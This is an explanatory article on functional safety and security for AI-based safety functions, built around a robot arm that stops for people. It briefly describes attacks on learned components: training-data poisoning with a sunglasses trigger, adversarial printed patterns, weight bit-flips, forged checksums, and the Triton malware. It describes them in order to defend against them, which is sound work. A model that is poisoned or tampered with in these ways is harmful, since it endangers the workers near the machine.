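# Software integrity and security in the functional safety of systems that use AI

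## Functional safety and the parts of a learned component

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything. Both examples come from IEC (2004), an introductory guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology.

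Protective systems of this sort once consisted entirely of hardware. Many now contain software, and some are starting to include neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers must ensure both that people can trust the software to do its job and that nobody can make it do anything else. They use the word "integrity" for both requirements, but with a different meaning for each.

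### A robot arm that stops for people

The basic vocabulary of functional safety comes from the standard IEC 61508. The main guidance document on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, adopts the same terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function is an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, in which the hazard does not pose an intolerable risk.

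For example, an industrial robot arm may move parts in a space where people also work. The hazard is the moving arm. A camera overlooks the space, a neural network checks each image for people, and when the network detects someone too close, the control system slows or stops the arm. Stopping is the safety function, and the safe state is an arm at rest with its brakes on. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) give this kind of protective stop, along with the emergency stop, as their example of a safety function.

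A complete requirement specifies what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC's guide gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, at safety integrity level 2. The arm's requirement can take the same form. When a person comes within two metres, the arm must come to rest within half a second, at safety integrity level 2, where the distance and time are assumed for illustration.

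Safety integrity is how likely a system is to perform its safety function correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. IEC 61508 grades it in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. The arm is assumed to need SIL 2. In a real factory, a risk assessment would set the level by weighing how badly the arm could hurt someone and how often people come near it. *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, funded by the UK Health and Safety Executive, describes one such method for machine controls, which was accepted for an annex of the machinery standard IEC 62061.

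### IEC 61508 and its companions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 the requirements for hardware, Part 3 those for software, and Part 4 the definitions. Parts 5 to 7 are guidance. They give example methods for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL), help with applying Parts 2 and 3, and a catalogue of techniques.

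IEC 61508 is a basic safety publication, so committees writing standards for a single industry should build on it where they can. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, lists several standards based on it, including IEC 62061 for machinery, IEC 61511 for the process industries and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants. A robot builder would ordinarily start from the machinery standard and encounter IEC 61508 through it.

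The requirements follow the system's lifecycle from concept and hazard analysis through specification, design, installation, validation, operation and modification to decommissioning. A Health and Safety Executive study of 34 control-system incidents, cited in IEC's overview, shows why the standard covers all these phases. Specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of the incidents (15 of them), changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, design and implementation in 15 per cent, operation and maintenance in another 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent. The sample is small, but specification was the primary cause more than twice as often as any other phase, and nearly two thirds of the failures were in place before the system entered service.

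The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 of the third edition for approval in June 2026. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, forecasts on its *Standards Development* page that the new edition will be published in early 2027.

Two companion documents are relevant to a system like the robot arm. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report on how far the concepts of IEC 61508 apply to AI, and it classifies AI technology on that basis. IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial control systems.

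### What SIL 2 means in numbers

Each SIL corresponds to a band of tolerable failure. The measure is the average probability that a function fails dangerously when called on if it has to act once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
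|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the probability of failure on demand. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without a safety function. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 increases the expected interval between deaths to about 800 years.

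People walk up to the robot arm many times a day, so the hourly column applies. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, paraphrases the SIL 2 band as at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running for a single arm. A thousand arms running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so at the lenient end of the band their manufacturer should expect the stop function to be lost almost nine times a year. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is near the arm at the time. The SIL 2 limit also covers the whole chain from camera to brake, so the neural network can account for only part of it.

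### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure arises by chance from physical wear or disturbance. Nobody can predict when a given part will break, but a large population of similar parts breaks at a fairly steady rate, and an engineer can calculate with that rate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides, shows how. For a single device the dominant term is approximately

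PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, λ is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that the device's self-checks miss, and T is the time between full tests. The division by two reflects that a fault which arises at a random moment between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. The slides give a pressure transmitter a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With yearly testing (T = 8,760 hours) the result is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, inside the SIL 2 band.

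The Association's full example is a pressure protection system with three transmitters, a logic unit and duplicated valves. Its calculated probability of failure is 1.29 × 10⁻³, a risk reduction factor of 777. When the calculation allows for imperfect tests and revised assumptions about shared causes of failure, the factor for the same equipment falls to 295. Both results are SIL 2, but the difference gives some idea of how much a result stated to three significant figures depends on judgement.

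The sum includes a λ of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the processor in that logic unit, but nothing for the program running on it. Software does not wear out, and a copy is as good as the original. Any fault in it has been there since a programmer wrote it or a tool introduced it, and the program fails whenever the triggering conditions recur. Such a failure is systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause in design or process and only a change to that cause removes it. Hardware can also fail systematically, for instance through a design error, but software failures are always systematic.

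Systematic failures do have a frequency in principle, since the conditions that trigger them occur at some rate. But nobody knows which conditions these are, because anyone who knew would fix the fault. In *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 1, IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It instead allows developers who meet all the requirements for a given SIL to treat the numerical target as achieved. For software, those requirements cover how people specify, design, code, test and modify it, and they grow stricter as the SIL rises. An element that meets them receives a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which is a grade of confidence that it is free enough of systematic faults for the corresponding SIL.

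A claim of SIL 2 therefore rests on calculations from measured rates for random failures and, for software, on a convention that careful methods produce sufficiently good programs. IEC bases this convention on industrial experience and judgement. The convention depends on the methods being suited to what is being developed, and much of a learned component is not produced by the methods that Part 3 describes.

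### Anatomy of a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, together with the software that runs it. The robot arm's learned component has at least seven parts.

| Part | In the robot arm | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Camera images in which annotators have marked every person | Data that stands in for a specification |
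| Training tools | A framework such as PyTorch, which adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the annotations | Ordinary software, used only in development |
| Weights | The numbers, often millions of them, that training fixes | Neither readable code nor a readable specification |
| Model description | The list of layers and how they connect, in a format such as ONNX | Ordinary software |
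| Compiler | Programs such as TensorRT and gcc, which translate the model into machine code | Ordinary software, used only in development |
| Inference software | The code that loads the weights and computes an answer from each image | Ordinary software |
| Processor and memory | The chip that performs the calculation and the memory that holds the weights | Hardware |

Most of the rows describe familiar kinds of component. A reviewer can check a matrix multiplication routine against the correct result without knowing that the matrices have anything to do with people and robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 compares a model without its weights to a software library or a compiler, because it contains little knowledge of the application and existing principles can often deal with it. Part 3 of IEC 61508 already sets requirements for development tools, including language translators and configuration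 management tools (IEC, 2010). These tools matter here because a faulty compiler can make a good network behave incorrectly. The processor and memory can fail randomly like any other hardware, so their failure rates go into the usual calculation, although the effects of a memory fault that alters a weight may be harder to foresee than those of a stuck valve.

The weights are the exception, partly because they came from data but also because they are too complex for ordinary review. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 separates three cases. In the first, an engineer sets the parameters of a simple model by hand, so they express knowledge that colleagues can review. In the second, a learning algorithm produces the parameters, but an engineer can afterwards analyse and verify them. If the arm used a model with two learned numbers, say a speed and a stopping distance, someone could compare both with the physics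 and approve them, and the existing standards would still apply. In the third case, typical of neural networks, nobody can understand or verify the parameters individually.

The failures that weights cause are nevertheless systematic. A network that overlooks a crouching worker in an image will normally do so again if it is given the same image. Its errors look random because the camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 mentions the idea of extending to AI the statistical assumptions that engineers use for random hardware failures and for software with a long service record, and calls the idea relatively novel.

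### Why there is no specification to check against

A reviewer can trace the requirement for the blade under its cover down to the code. A switch changes position when the cover is lifted by 5 mm, the program reads the switch as one input, and a line or two of code cuts the power when that input changes. At each step, the reviewer has a written statement and something to compare with it.

The robot arm's top-level requirement is just as clear, but the next level down has to define "person". No engineer can write out which patterns of brightness and colour amount to a person who may be kneeling, carrying a box or half hidden by a pallet. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty about specifying that an image contains a car. Developers instead collect annotated examples and choose a loss function, a formula that scores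 how far the network's answers lie from the annotations. The training tools then adjust the weights to lower the score. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the choice of data and loss function replaces a formal specification, so a reviewer has no individual statements to which a particular behaviour could be traced.

A specification made of examples is always incomplete. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different forms, so any collection of photographs covers a negligible fraction of them. The component's behavior between the examples depends on an assumption, which the National Academies describe as a form of smoothness, that inputs lying between training examples should get answers lying between the examples' labels. Some learning algorithms do not do this reliably.

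The examples may also specify the wrong thing. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If everyone in the robot arm's training images wears a yellow safety vest, the component may likewise learn to detect yellow vests rather than people, because nothing in the data contradicts that rule. The error might not show until a visitor in a grey jacket approached the arm. Annotators also make mistakes, and if they fail to mark a person in an image, the component is in effect trained to keep the arm moving when someone is there.

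Repairs are harder for the same reason. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design protective measures so that they do not interfere with one another, and can test each one separately. If the arm's developers add a thousand images of crouching workers to the training data, training also changes weights used to detect standing people, and the developers cannot tell from the new images alone whether the arm still detects standing people as well as before.

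Testing also provides less assurance for a learned component. The branches in a conventional program correspond roughly to the cases in its specification, so tests that run every branch exercise most of what the program is supposed to do. A typical image-recognition network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. One photograph of an empty factory floor can execute nearly every line of the inference software, and the developers would still know almost nothing about whether the robot arm stops for someone kneeling behind a pallet.

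## Two meanings of integrity

In functional safety, "integrity" refers to how reliably a system does its job, while in security it refers to whether anyone has changed something without permission. For example, a short program can check whether the weights of a robot arm's AI model have changed since yesterday, but nobody can judge whether those weights are right by reading them.

Chinese presents a similar difficulty because it uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) separates the two by what usually causes the harm. Safety deals with hazards, component failures, operating errors and foreseeable misuse, while security deals with an opponent who has a goal and adapts to the defences.

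### Safety integrity

In a draft of Part 4 of IEC 61508, IEC (1997) defined safety integrity as a probability under stated conditions and over a stated period of time, and the edition in force does the same. For the robot arm, the period may be an hour of operation, and the conditions might include a range of lighting levels and a clean lens. Every cause of failure that leads to an unsafe state lowers the probability. IEC's examples are hardware failures, software-induced failures and electrical interference.

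Safety integrity has a hardware part, for random hardware failures, and a systematic part, for systematic failures. Only dangerous failures count in either part. For example, a robot arm that stops when nobody is near has failed, but not dangerously. Software safety integrity measures how likely the software is to achieve its safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time. It belongs to the systematic part because software fails only systematically.

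Nobody can normally calculate that likelihood, so engineers use "SIL 2 software" as shorthand. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* explains that the term means software whose developers applied techniques suited to a SIL 2 function. The 2017 entry for *safety integrity* in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, is adapted from a railway standard and uses "ability" where Part 4 uses "probability".

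These definitions apply to the weights as well as the code. In the 2010 edition of Part 4, IEC defines software to include data, and notes that it added "data" to an older definition. It also treats software as independent of the medium that holds it. On this reading, damage to a memory chip corrupts one copy of the weights but leaves the software unchanged, so it counts as a hardware problem.

Systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, applies to a single element, such as a sensor or a piece of software. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) quotes the full definition from Part 4, which ties the grade to a specified function and to use in accordance with the element's safety manual. Its example is a temperature transmitter with SC 2. The grade covers only measuring temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, and only if people install, use and maintain the transmitter as the manual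 instructs. A component could also perform very well but have no systematic capability, because nobody had gathered any grounds for confidence in it.

Engineers can sometimes raise the grade by combining sufficiently independent elements, such as two SC 1 elements to reach SC 2, but the grade rises by at most one however many elements they add. A second processor running the same weights would not qualify, because it would overlook the same crouching worker at the same moment. Comparing the two copies of the weights could still reveal that one of them had changed, so the duplicate helps with integrity in the security sense but not with software safety integrity.

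### Data integrity and the other security properties

Security specialists commonly divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that nobody has changed data or code without authority, and availability means that the system works when an authorised user needs it. Integrity in this sense is also called "data integrity", which helps distinguish it from safety integrity.

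*MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (2017), a paper on a set of C programming rules, defines integrity for both safety and security as the absence of improper alterations to a system under normal and exceptional conditions. The role of integrity in the two fields then differs only in whether the exceptional condition is an accident or an attack. This definition works well for a corrupted memory chip but less well for a neural network that has been wrong since training, because nothing has altered the network.

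IEC 62443, the series on industrial cybersecurity, has seven foundational requirements. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) assigns four of them to integrity: identifying users, controlling what they may do, protecting the system against alteration, and responding to events in time. It assigns data confidentiality and restricted data flow to confidentiality, and the remaining requirement to availability.

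The relative importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability depends on the system. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a UK professional body, ranks integrity and availability highest for safety applications. Availability generally comes first in networking, and confidentiality may matter most in IT.

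In a safety system, the safety function is the one that has to be available. If someone unplugs the camera and the arm stops in response, the factory loses production but nobody gets hurt. If someone floods the controller with requests, so that each image takes two seconds to process, the arm keeps working but can no longer stop within half a second.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* says that confidentiality often plays a minor role for safety systems, and that encrypting all data might complicate testing and maintenance. The Institution of Engineering and Technology warns against neglecting confidentiality, because it helps to keep unauthorised people out and stops weaknesses from becoming widely known. For example, a list of images that the arm's network gets wrong is an ordinary test record for the developers, but an attacker could use it to cause those errors deliberately. The Institution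 also warns about retired equipment, because an old unit sold on eBay can expose everyone who still runs the same version.

These positions are compatible because a manufacturer can keep its keys, weights and test failures secret without encrypting every message between the camera and the controller. The case for secrecy is also stronger for a learned component than for a relay, since anyone with a copy of the weights can search at leisure for inputs that mislead the network.

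### Six cases from the robot arm

The two kinds of integrity are easy to define separately but harder to tell apart in some cases. In the table below, safety integrity fails if this particular arm is less likely to stop for a person than its specification requires, and data integrity fails if an unauthorised change has occurred. Both bit flips happen in the controller's working memory while the arm is running. A signed model carries cryptographic proof that it came from its developer. Poisoned data is training data that someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave.

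| Case | Safety integrity | Data integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit in the weights | Fails if the bit matters (hardware part) | Fails, without an attacker |
| An attacker flips the same bit | Fails if the bit matters | Fails |
| Authentic, signed model with bad training | Inadequate from the start (software part) | Holds |
| Signed model with poisoned training data | Inadequate from the start (software part) | Holds for the weights, usually fails for the training data |
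| Untouched model that a printed pattern misleads | Fails if the stated conditions cover the pattern | Holds |
| Altered model that happens to perform as well | Holds, but without evidence | Fails |

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which will almost certainly make no difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could make the network's output meaningless. Radiation flips bits at random, so engineers can measure how often this happens in a given type of memory and include that rate in the calculation of hardware failures. An attacker would choose the exponent bit, and might flip it in every machine of the same type on the same night. The measured rate doesn't apply to such an attack, even though the altered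 weight is the same.

A badly trained model can have perfect data integrity. For example, a network that learned to detect yellow vests instead of people overlooks a visitor in a grey jacket, even if its file is exactly the one its developers trained and signed.

When training data is poisoned, the harmful change happens before the weights exist. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the example of someone adding sunglasses to the training images for a face recognition system. The model may learn to associate sunglasses with a feature it recognises, and so admit an unauthorised person to a hazardous facility. The developers would then sign a model that faithfully reflects its training data. Whether integrity was lost depends on whether one means the integrity of the weights or of the images. The case is even harder to classify if an attacker publishes misleading photographs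 on the web and the developers collect them, because the attacker intended harm but nobody changed a file without authority.

A printed pattern on a shirt may make the network overlook the person wearing it, without any change to the system. The weights are intact, and the image accurately records what was in front of the lens. The Institution lists a similar case, a defaced road sign, as a security threat. Of the three security properties, availability arguably fits best, because the safety function is absent when a person needs it. However, people normally use that term for crashes and overloads.

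Whether safety integrity has failed depends on the conditions stated in the specification. If the specification requires the arm to detect any person in any clothing, the arm has failed. If it lists particular kinds of clothing, the manufacturer could argue that the shirt was outside the stated conditions, although this would not make the wearer any safer.

For the last case, suppose a technician, without permission, replaces the weights with a compressed version to make the arm respond faster. The new version detects people just as reliably, so the probability that the arm stops does not change. However, the original model's systematic capability does not carry over, because the tests and reviews that justified it covered a different file. Someone would have to repeat the tests to know that the two versions perform equally well.

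### Checksums and signatures

Engineers often protect stored data with a checksum, a short number computed from the data and stored with it. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number and divides it by a fixed number, the generator, without carrying or borrowing. The remainder is the checksum. When the controller reads the data back, it repeats the division and compares the new remainder with the stored one.

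In a 3-bit version with the generator 1011, the data 1101, followed by three zeros, leave the remainder 001. If the second bit flips, the data become 1001 and the remainder becomes 110, which does not match. A 3-bit remainder has eight possible values, so completely scrambled data will match the old remainder about one time in eight.

A 32-bit CRC has 2³² possible remainders, so it fails to detect a random corruption with a probability of about 2⁻³², or 1 in 4.3 billion. It always detects a single flipped bit. Even if something scrambled the arm's stored weights every hour, corruption would go undetected about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, which is hundreds of times lower than the strict end of the SIL 2 band.

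The same check gives no protection against a deliberate change. The generator is public and the calculation uses no secret, so someone who changes 1101 to 1001 can work out the new remainder, 110, and write it over the old one. An attacker who cannot change the stored checksum can still alter the weights at will and then adjust other bits until the remainder is the same as before. With a 32-bit CRC, adjusting the lowest bits of a few dozen weights is enough, and this has almost no effect on the network. The figure of 2⁻³² therefore applies only to random corruption.

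A message authentication code closes this gap by including a secret key in the calculation. Without the key, an attacker can do little better than guess, and a guess at a 128-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But the controller needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts the key from one arm can forge codes for every arm that shares it.

A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The developer signs the weights file with a private key, and each arm checks the signature with a public key, which an attacker cannot use to produce new signatures. However, an attacker who replaced the public key or the code that performs the check could load any model. Data integrity here also depends on keeping the private key confidential, since anyone who steals it can sign any file.

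A controller typically verifies the signature at start-up, when it copies the weights from storage into working memory. If the arm then runs for a month, it uses that copy the whole time. A bit that flips in the copy on the second day can stay flipped until the next restart, even though the file in storage still has a valid signature.

Error-correcting memory deals with most flips from radiation, and the controller can also recheck the working copy of the weights every few minutes. A CRC is enough for this check if accidents are the only concern. If an attacker can write to the memory, the controller needs a keyed code or a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, with the key or the reference value stored where the attacker cannot reach it. Even then, the arm runs on any altered weights until the next check.

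A signature check at start-up therefore detects only one of the six cases, the technician's compressed model, which is also the only case that does not reduce safety. The check misses both bit flips because they happen after it runs, and it accepts the other three models because they are authentic.

### What each kind of integrity implies about the other

Neither kind of integrity guarantees the other. The badly trained network has data integrity without adequate safety integrity, and the compressed version has safety integrity without data integrity.

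Data integrity is still valuable for safety because developers test one file in a laboratory, and their results apply to a thousand arms only if all of those arms run the same file. If the tests show that the network fails to detect one person in a thousand, data integrity preserves that performance, whether or not it is good enough. If data integrity fails, the arm may be as safe as before, but the test results are no longer evidence of that.

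Good performance is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. An attacker might make the arm ignore only people who wear a particular badge and leave its behaviour on all other images unchanged. Ordinary tests would then give the same results as before the attack.

Neither notion of integrity deals easily with poisoned data and misleading patterns, because the harm arrives through data that the system is supposed to accept. Conventional systems have this problem to a lesser degree. A designer can list the few ways to defeat the switch on a hinged cover, such as taping it down, but nobody can list all the images that would mislead the arm's network. The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends checking training data for tampering, and suggests filters or other guards on what reaches the sensors. These measures protect the data that goes into the model, which a signature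 on the weights cannot do.

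## Does safety require security?

A robot arm whose network has learned to detect yellow vests instead of people is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it. It is less clear whether anyone can call an arm safe without considering tampering. A group of safety engineers in London has argued since 2013 that nobody can. Their slogan is "if it's not secure, it's not safe", and they call their approach "security-informed safety".

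### The argument for security-informed safety

The argument is about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Security-Informed Safety* (2013), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud worked through an outline safety case to see which parts would change once its authors took attackers into account. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

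1. A safety case is about the software that somebody assessed.
2. An attacker may be able to replace that software, alter it or mislead it.
3. A case that ignores this possibility rests on an assumption without evidence, namely that the software in use is the assessed software and that nobody is misleading it.
4. Therefore, if nobody has shown that a system is adequately secure, nobody has shown that it is safe.

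The outline case is for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. Evaluators test an example of the device, not the unit that a customer buys, so the case also needs a claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent unit. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim tricky to support, even when the changes to a digital system are small. BSI, the UK's national standards body, lists 24 common but unreliable assumptions in *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), one of which is that a product arrives with its integrity intact.

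Configuration control, which means tracking and approving every version of a system's parts, helps support the claim of equivalence. For both safety and security, the Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends extending it to data, algorithm development and third-party code in systems that use AI.

The outline case also includes a claim that the device will keep working. Engineers usually support it by considering accidental events, such as component failures. If they also consider attackers, they have to allow for protection that weakens as attackers improve, which may shorten the equipment's useful life. The hazards stay the same, since a moving arm can injure someone whether or not anybody intends it to, but an attacker can make the injury more likely.

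A manufacturer that lists "no attacks" among the stated conditions for SIL 2 to avoid the argument only moves the unsupported assumption to the factory, where someone still has to show that it holds. Similar exclusions used to be common. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), safety engineers often worked under explicit instructions to leave out malicious action.

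The slogan is stronger than the conclusion in step 4. Suppose an arm has a serious flaw in its update software, but no attacker ever finds it, and for 20 years the arm stops whenever someone approaches. In one sense it was safe all along, although its manufacturer had no grounds for saying so. The IET words the slogan more carefully, saying that if a system isn't secure, "you can't be confident it's safe".

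Later publications contain both versions. *Security informed safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) calls a safety case that omits security "incomplete and unconvincing", which is a criticism of the evidence. *Security-Informed Safety*, a paper on smart devices by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, also states that an insecure safety-critical system isn't safe, which is a claim about the system itself. The UK's National Protective Security Authority adopts both wordings in its 2023 guidance page, *Security-informed safety*.

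Only the version about evidence follows from the four steps. That version is enough in practice, because a manufacturer must justify selling the arm before anyone knows whether an attacker will find the flaw.

### One successful attack in 100 years

SIL 2 allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose that attackers disable the stop function of a particular arm once in 100 years of operation. A hundred years contain 876,000 hours, so the rate is

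1 / 876,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

One attack per century therefore exceeds the limit, even without counting other causes such as a worn brake or a failed processor. If attacks could account for only a tenth of the limit, to leave room for those causes, the limit would allow at most one attack on the arm about every 1,140 years.

Engineers do not normally add an attack rate to the SIL calculation, which counts only random hardware failures. The comparison still gives an idea of how rare successful attacks would have to be.

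Nobody could defend a figure of one attack in 100 years, or any other figure. Suppose that a thousand arms run around the clock for about four months, accumulating three million hours without a successful attack. If attacks arrived at random and at a constant rate, this record would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if someone published a working attack the next day, all thousand arms could fail within a week. The record and the calculation would not have predicted these failures, even though both were correct.

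The likelihood of an attack can change quickly even if the equipment does not. According to the IET, an attack that once required the resources of a state can become possible for amateurs who run other people's programs. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, which found that industrial incidents had increased by a factor of 1.7. If the rate for the robot arm had been one attack in 150 years, the same increase would raise it to one in 88 years, a rate above the SIL 2 limit.

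### Do attacks have a probability?

Some engineers conclude that it makes no sense to talk about the probability of an attack. *The Notion of Security Risk* (Ladkin, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to cause damage somewhere. No engineering method can estimate how often that happens. Ladkin instead grades a vulnerability by how few barriers remain between it and an accident. The examples in the table apply his five levels to the robot arm.

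| Level | State of the vulnerability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows about it | A flaw lets the update software accept unsigned weights |
| 2 | Someone knows about it, but nobody has a way to exploit it | A researcher notices the flaw |
| 3 | A way to exploit it exists | Someone writes a program that uses the flaw |
| 4 | Someone also has a way into this particular system | The program is on a laptop that a technician connects to the arm |
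| 5 | The attack is in place | The altered weights are on the arm |

The arm is physically identical at levels 1 to 4, but its chance of failing may change enormously from one level to another, because that chance depends on what people know, what they want and where they can get access. At level 1, the flaw can cause harm only by accident, and how often it does so is an ordinary safety matter.

Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the possible harm. He also distinguishes attacks that modify the system from those that only misuse its normal inputs, and attacks that run automatically from those that a person must trigger. The IET suggests using the difficulty of an attack instead of its likelihood, or considering severity alone when the likelihood is too uncertain.

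These methods avoid putting a false number on the likelihood of an attack, but the decision still depends on that likelihood. As the IET acknowledges, a manufacturer that declares the arm ready for use is implicitly judging that a successful attack is unlikely enough.

The lack of a probability for attacks is a good objection to the calculation with one attack in 100 years, but not to security-informed safety. Functional safety already covers software faults, which nobody can quantify either. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) makes this comparison explicitly, noting that targeted attacks do not occur randomly and that the flaws they exploit are systematic, as software faults are.

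Ladkin concludes that security is important for functional safety. An attacker can create a hazard, make an existing hazard more frequent or stop a safety function from working. In his example, engineers accept the risk from an electrical protection device because experience suggests that it will malfunction once a year. If an intruder reprograms the device each day so that it malfunctions, and someone resets it each time, the hazard occurs 365 times as often as engineers assumed in the safety analysis.

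### Is an isolated system secure enough?

The robot arm is harder to attack if it has no internet connection, but its manufacturer may then believe that attackers cannot reach it at all. On Ladkin's scale, strict isolation and tightly controlled access can keep an attack that needs to modify the system from getting past level 3.

However, Bloomfield and colleagues say the "air gap" between a safety system and the outside world is often a myth. The arm needs new weights from time to time, and somebody has to bring them in. As in an example from BSI, a technician might plug in a wireless adapter to install an update, get called away and leave it there. An insider does not have to cross the gap, and an attack through the camera, such as a misleading pattern on a shirt, does not need a network connection.

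BSI concludes that leaving a safety system unchanged and surrounding it with security measures that are kept up to date is not an effective model, because security restricts the design of the safety system itself. The IET also calls this "protective shell" a common misconception, partly because software updates and suppliers regularly cross the boundary.

Isolation is therefore a security measure, and it needs evidence like any other. For the robot arm, the evidence might include a list of every port and wireless interface, a record of who can open the cabinet, and the procedure for bringing in new weights.

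### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These Schneider Electric Triconex controllers are designed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to the safety system and installed malware now known as Triton. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

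Triton altered the controllers' firmware, which is their built-in software. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware, found that it could read and change the controllers' memory and run additional code on request. The malware changed only the copy of the firmware in working memory, so a check of only the permanent copy, which was in memory that cannot change, would have found nothing wrong.

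The attackers used Triton in June and again in August 2017. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Investigators then discovered the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

Triton shows that attackers target safety systems, and the FBI warns that someone could design a similar attack for other manufacturers' equipment. The controllers worked as intended when they detected a malfunction and triggered the automatic shutdown, but the attackers' own mistakes caused that malfunction. Malware without those bugs might have given the controllers nothing to detect, so the shutdown is only limited reassurance. One attack is also weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

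ICS-CERT points out that Triton would not have done anything catastrophic by itself. Safety controllers do not run the plant, so a plant that is working normally keeps working without them. To cause physical harm, attackers would also have had to disturb the plant. But an attacker who disabled the robot arm's stop function would only have to wait for someone to approach the arm, which happens many times a day.

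In August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were preparing AI-generated scripts for use against Siemens S7 controllers, which are ordinary industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies called this an active threat and named safety incidents among the possible consequences. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) lists manufacturing among the sectors at risk.

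The warning describes only reconnaissance and preparation, so it is not evidence that anyone has used AI to defeat a safety function. It does suggest that more people may soon be able to try. In an isolated laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI agents achieved every objective in eight industrial attack scenarios, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. So an assessment from a few years ago may already be out of date if it assumed that attackers lack specialist knowledge.

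### Can separate teams handle the two risks?

Another response is to accept that attacks matter but leave them to a security team with its own methods and approval process. Braband proposes separating the two subjects as far as possible in railway automation, and he defends this again in *Safety vs. Security* (2023). Separation has practical advantages because the two jobs require different skills and security evidence goes out of date quickly. A safety assessor should not have to review the arm's braking distance again because someone has found a flaw in a network driver.

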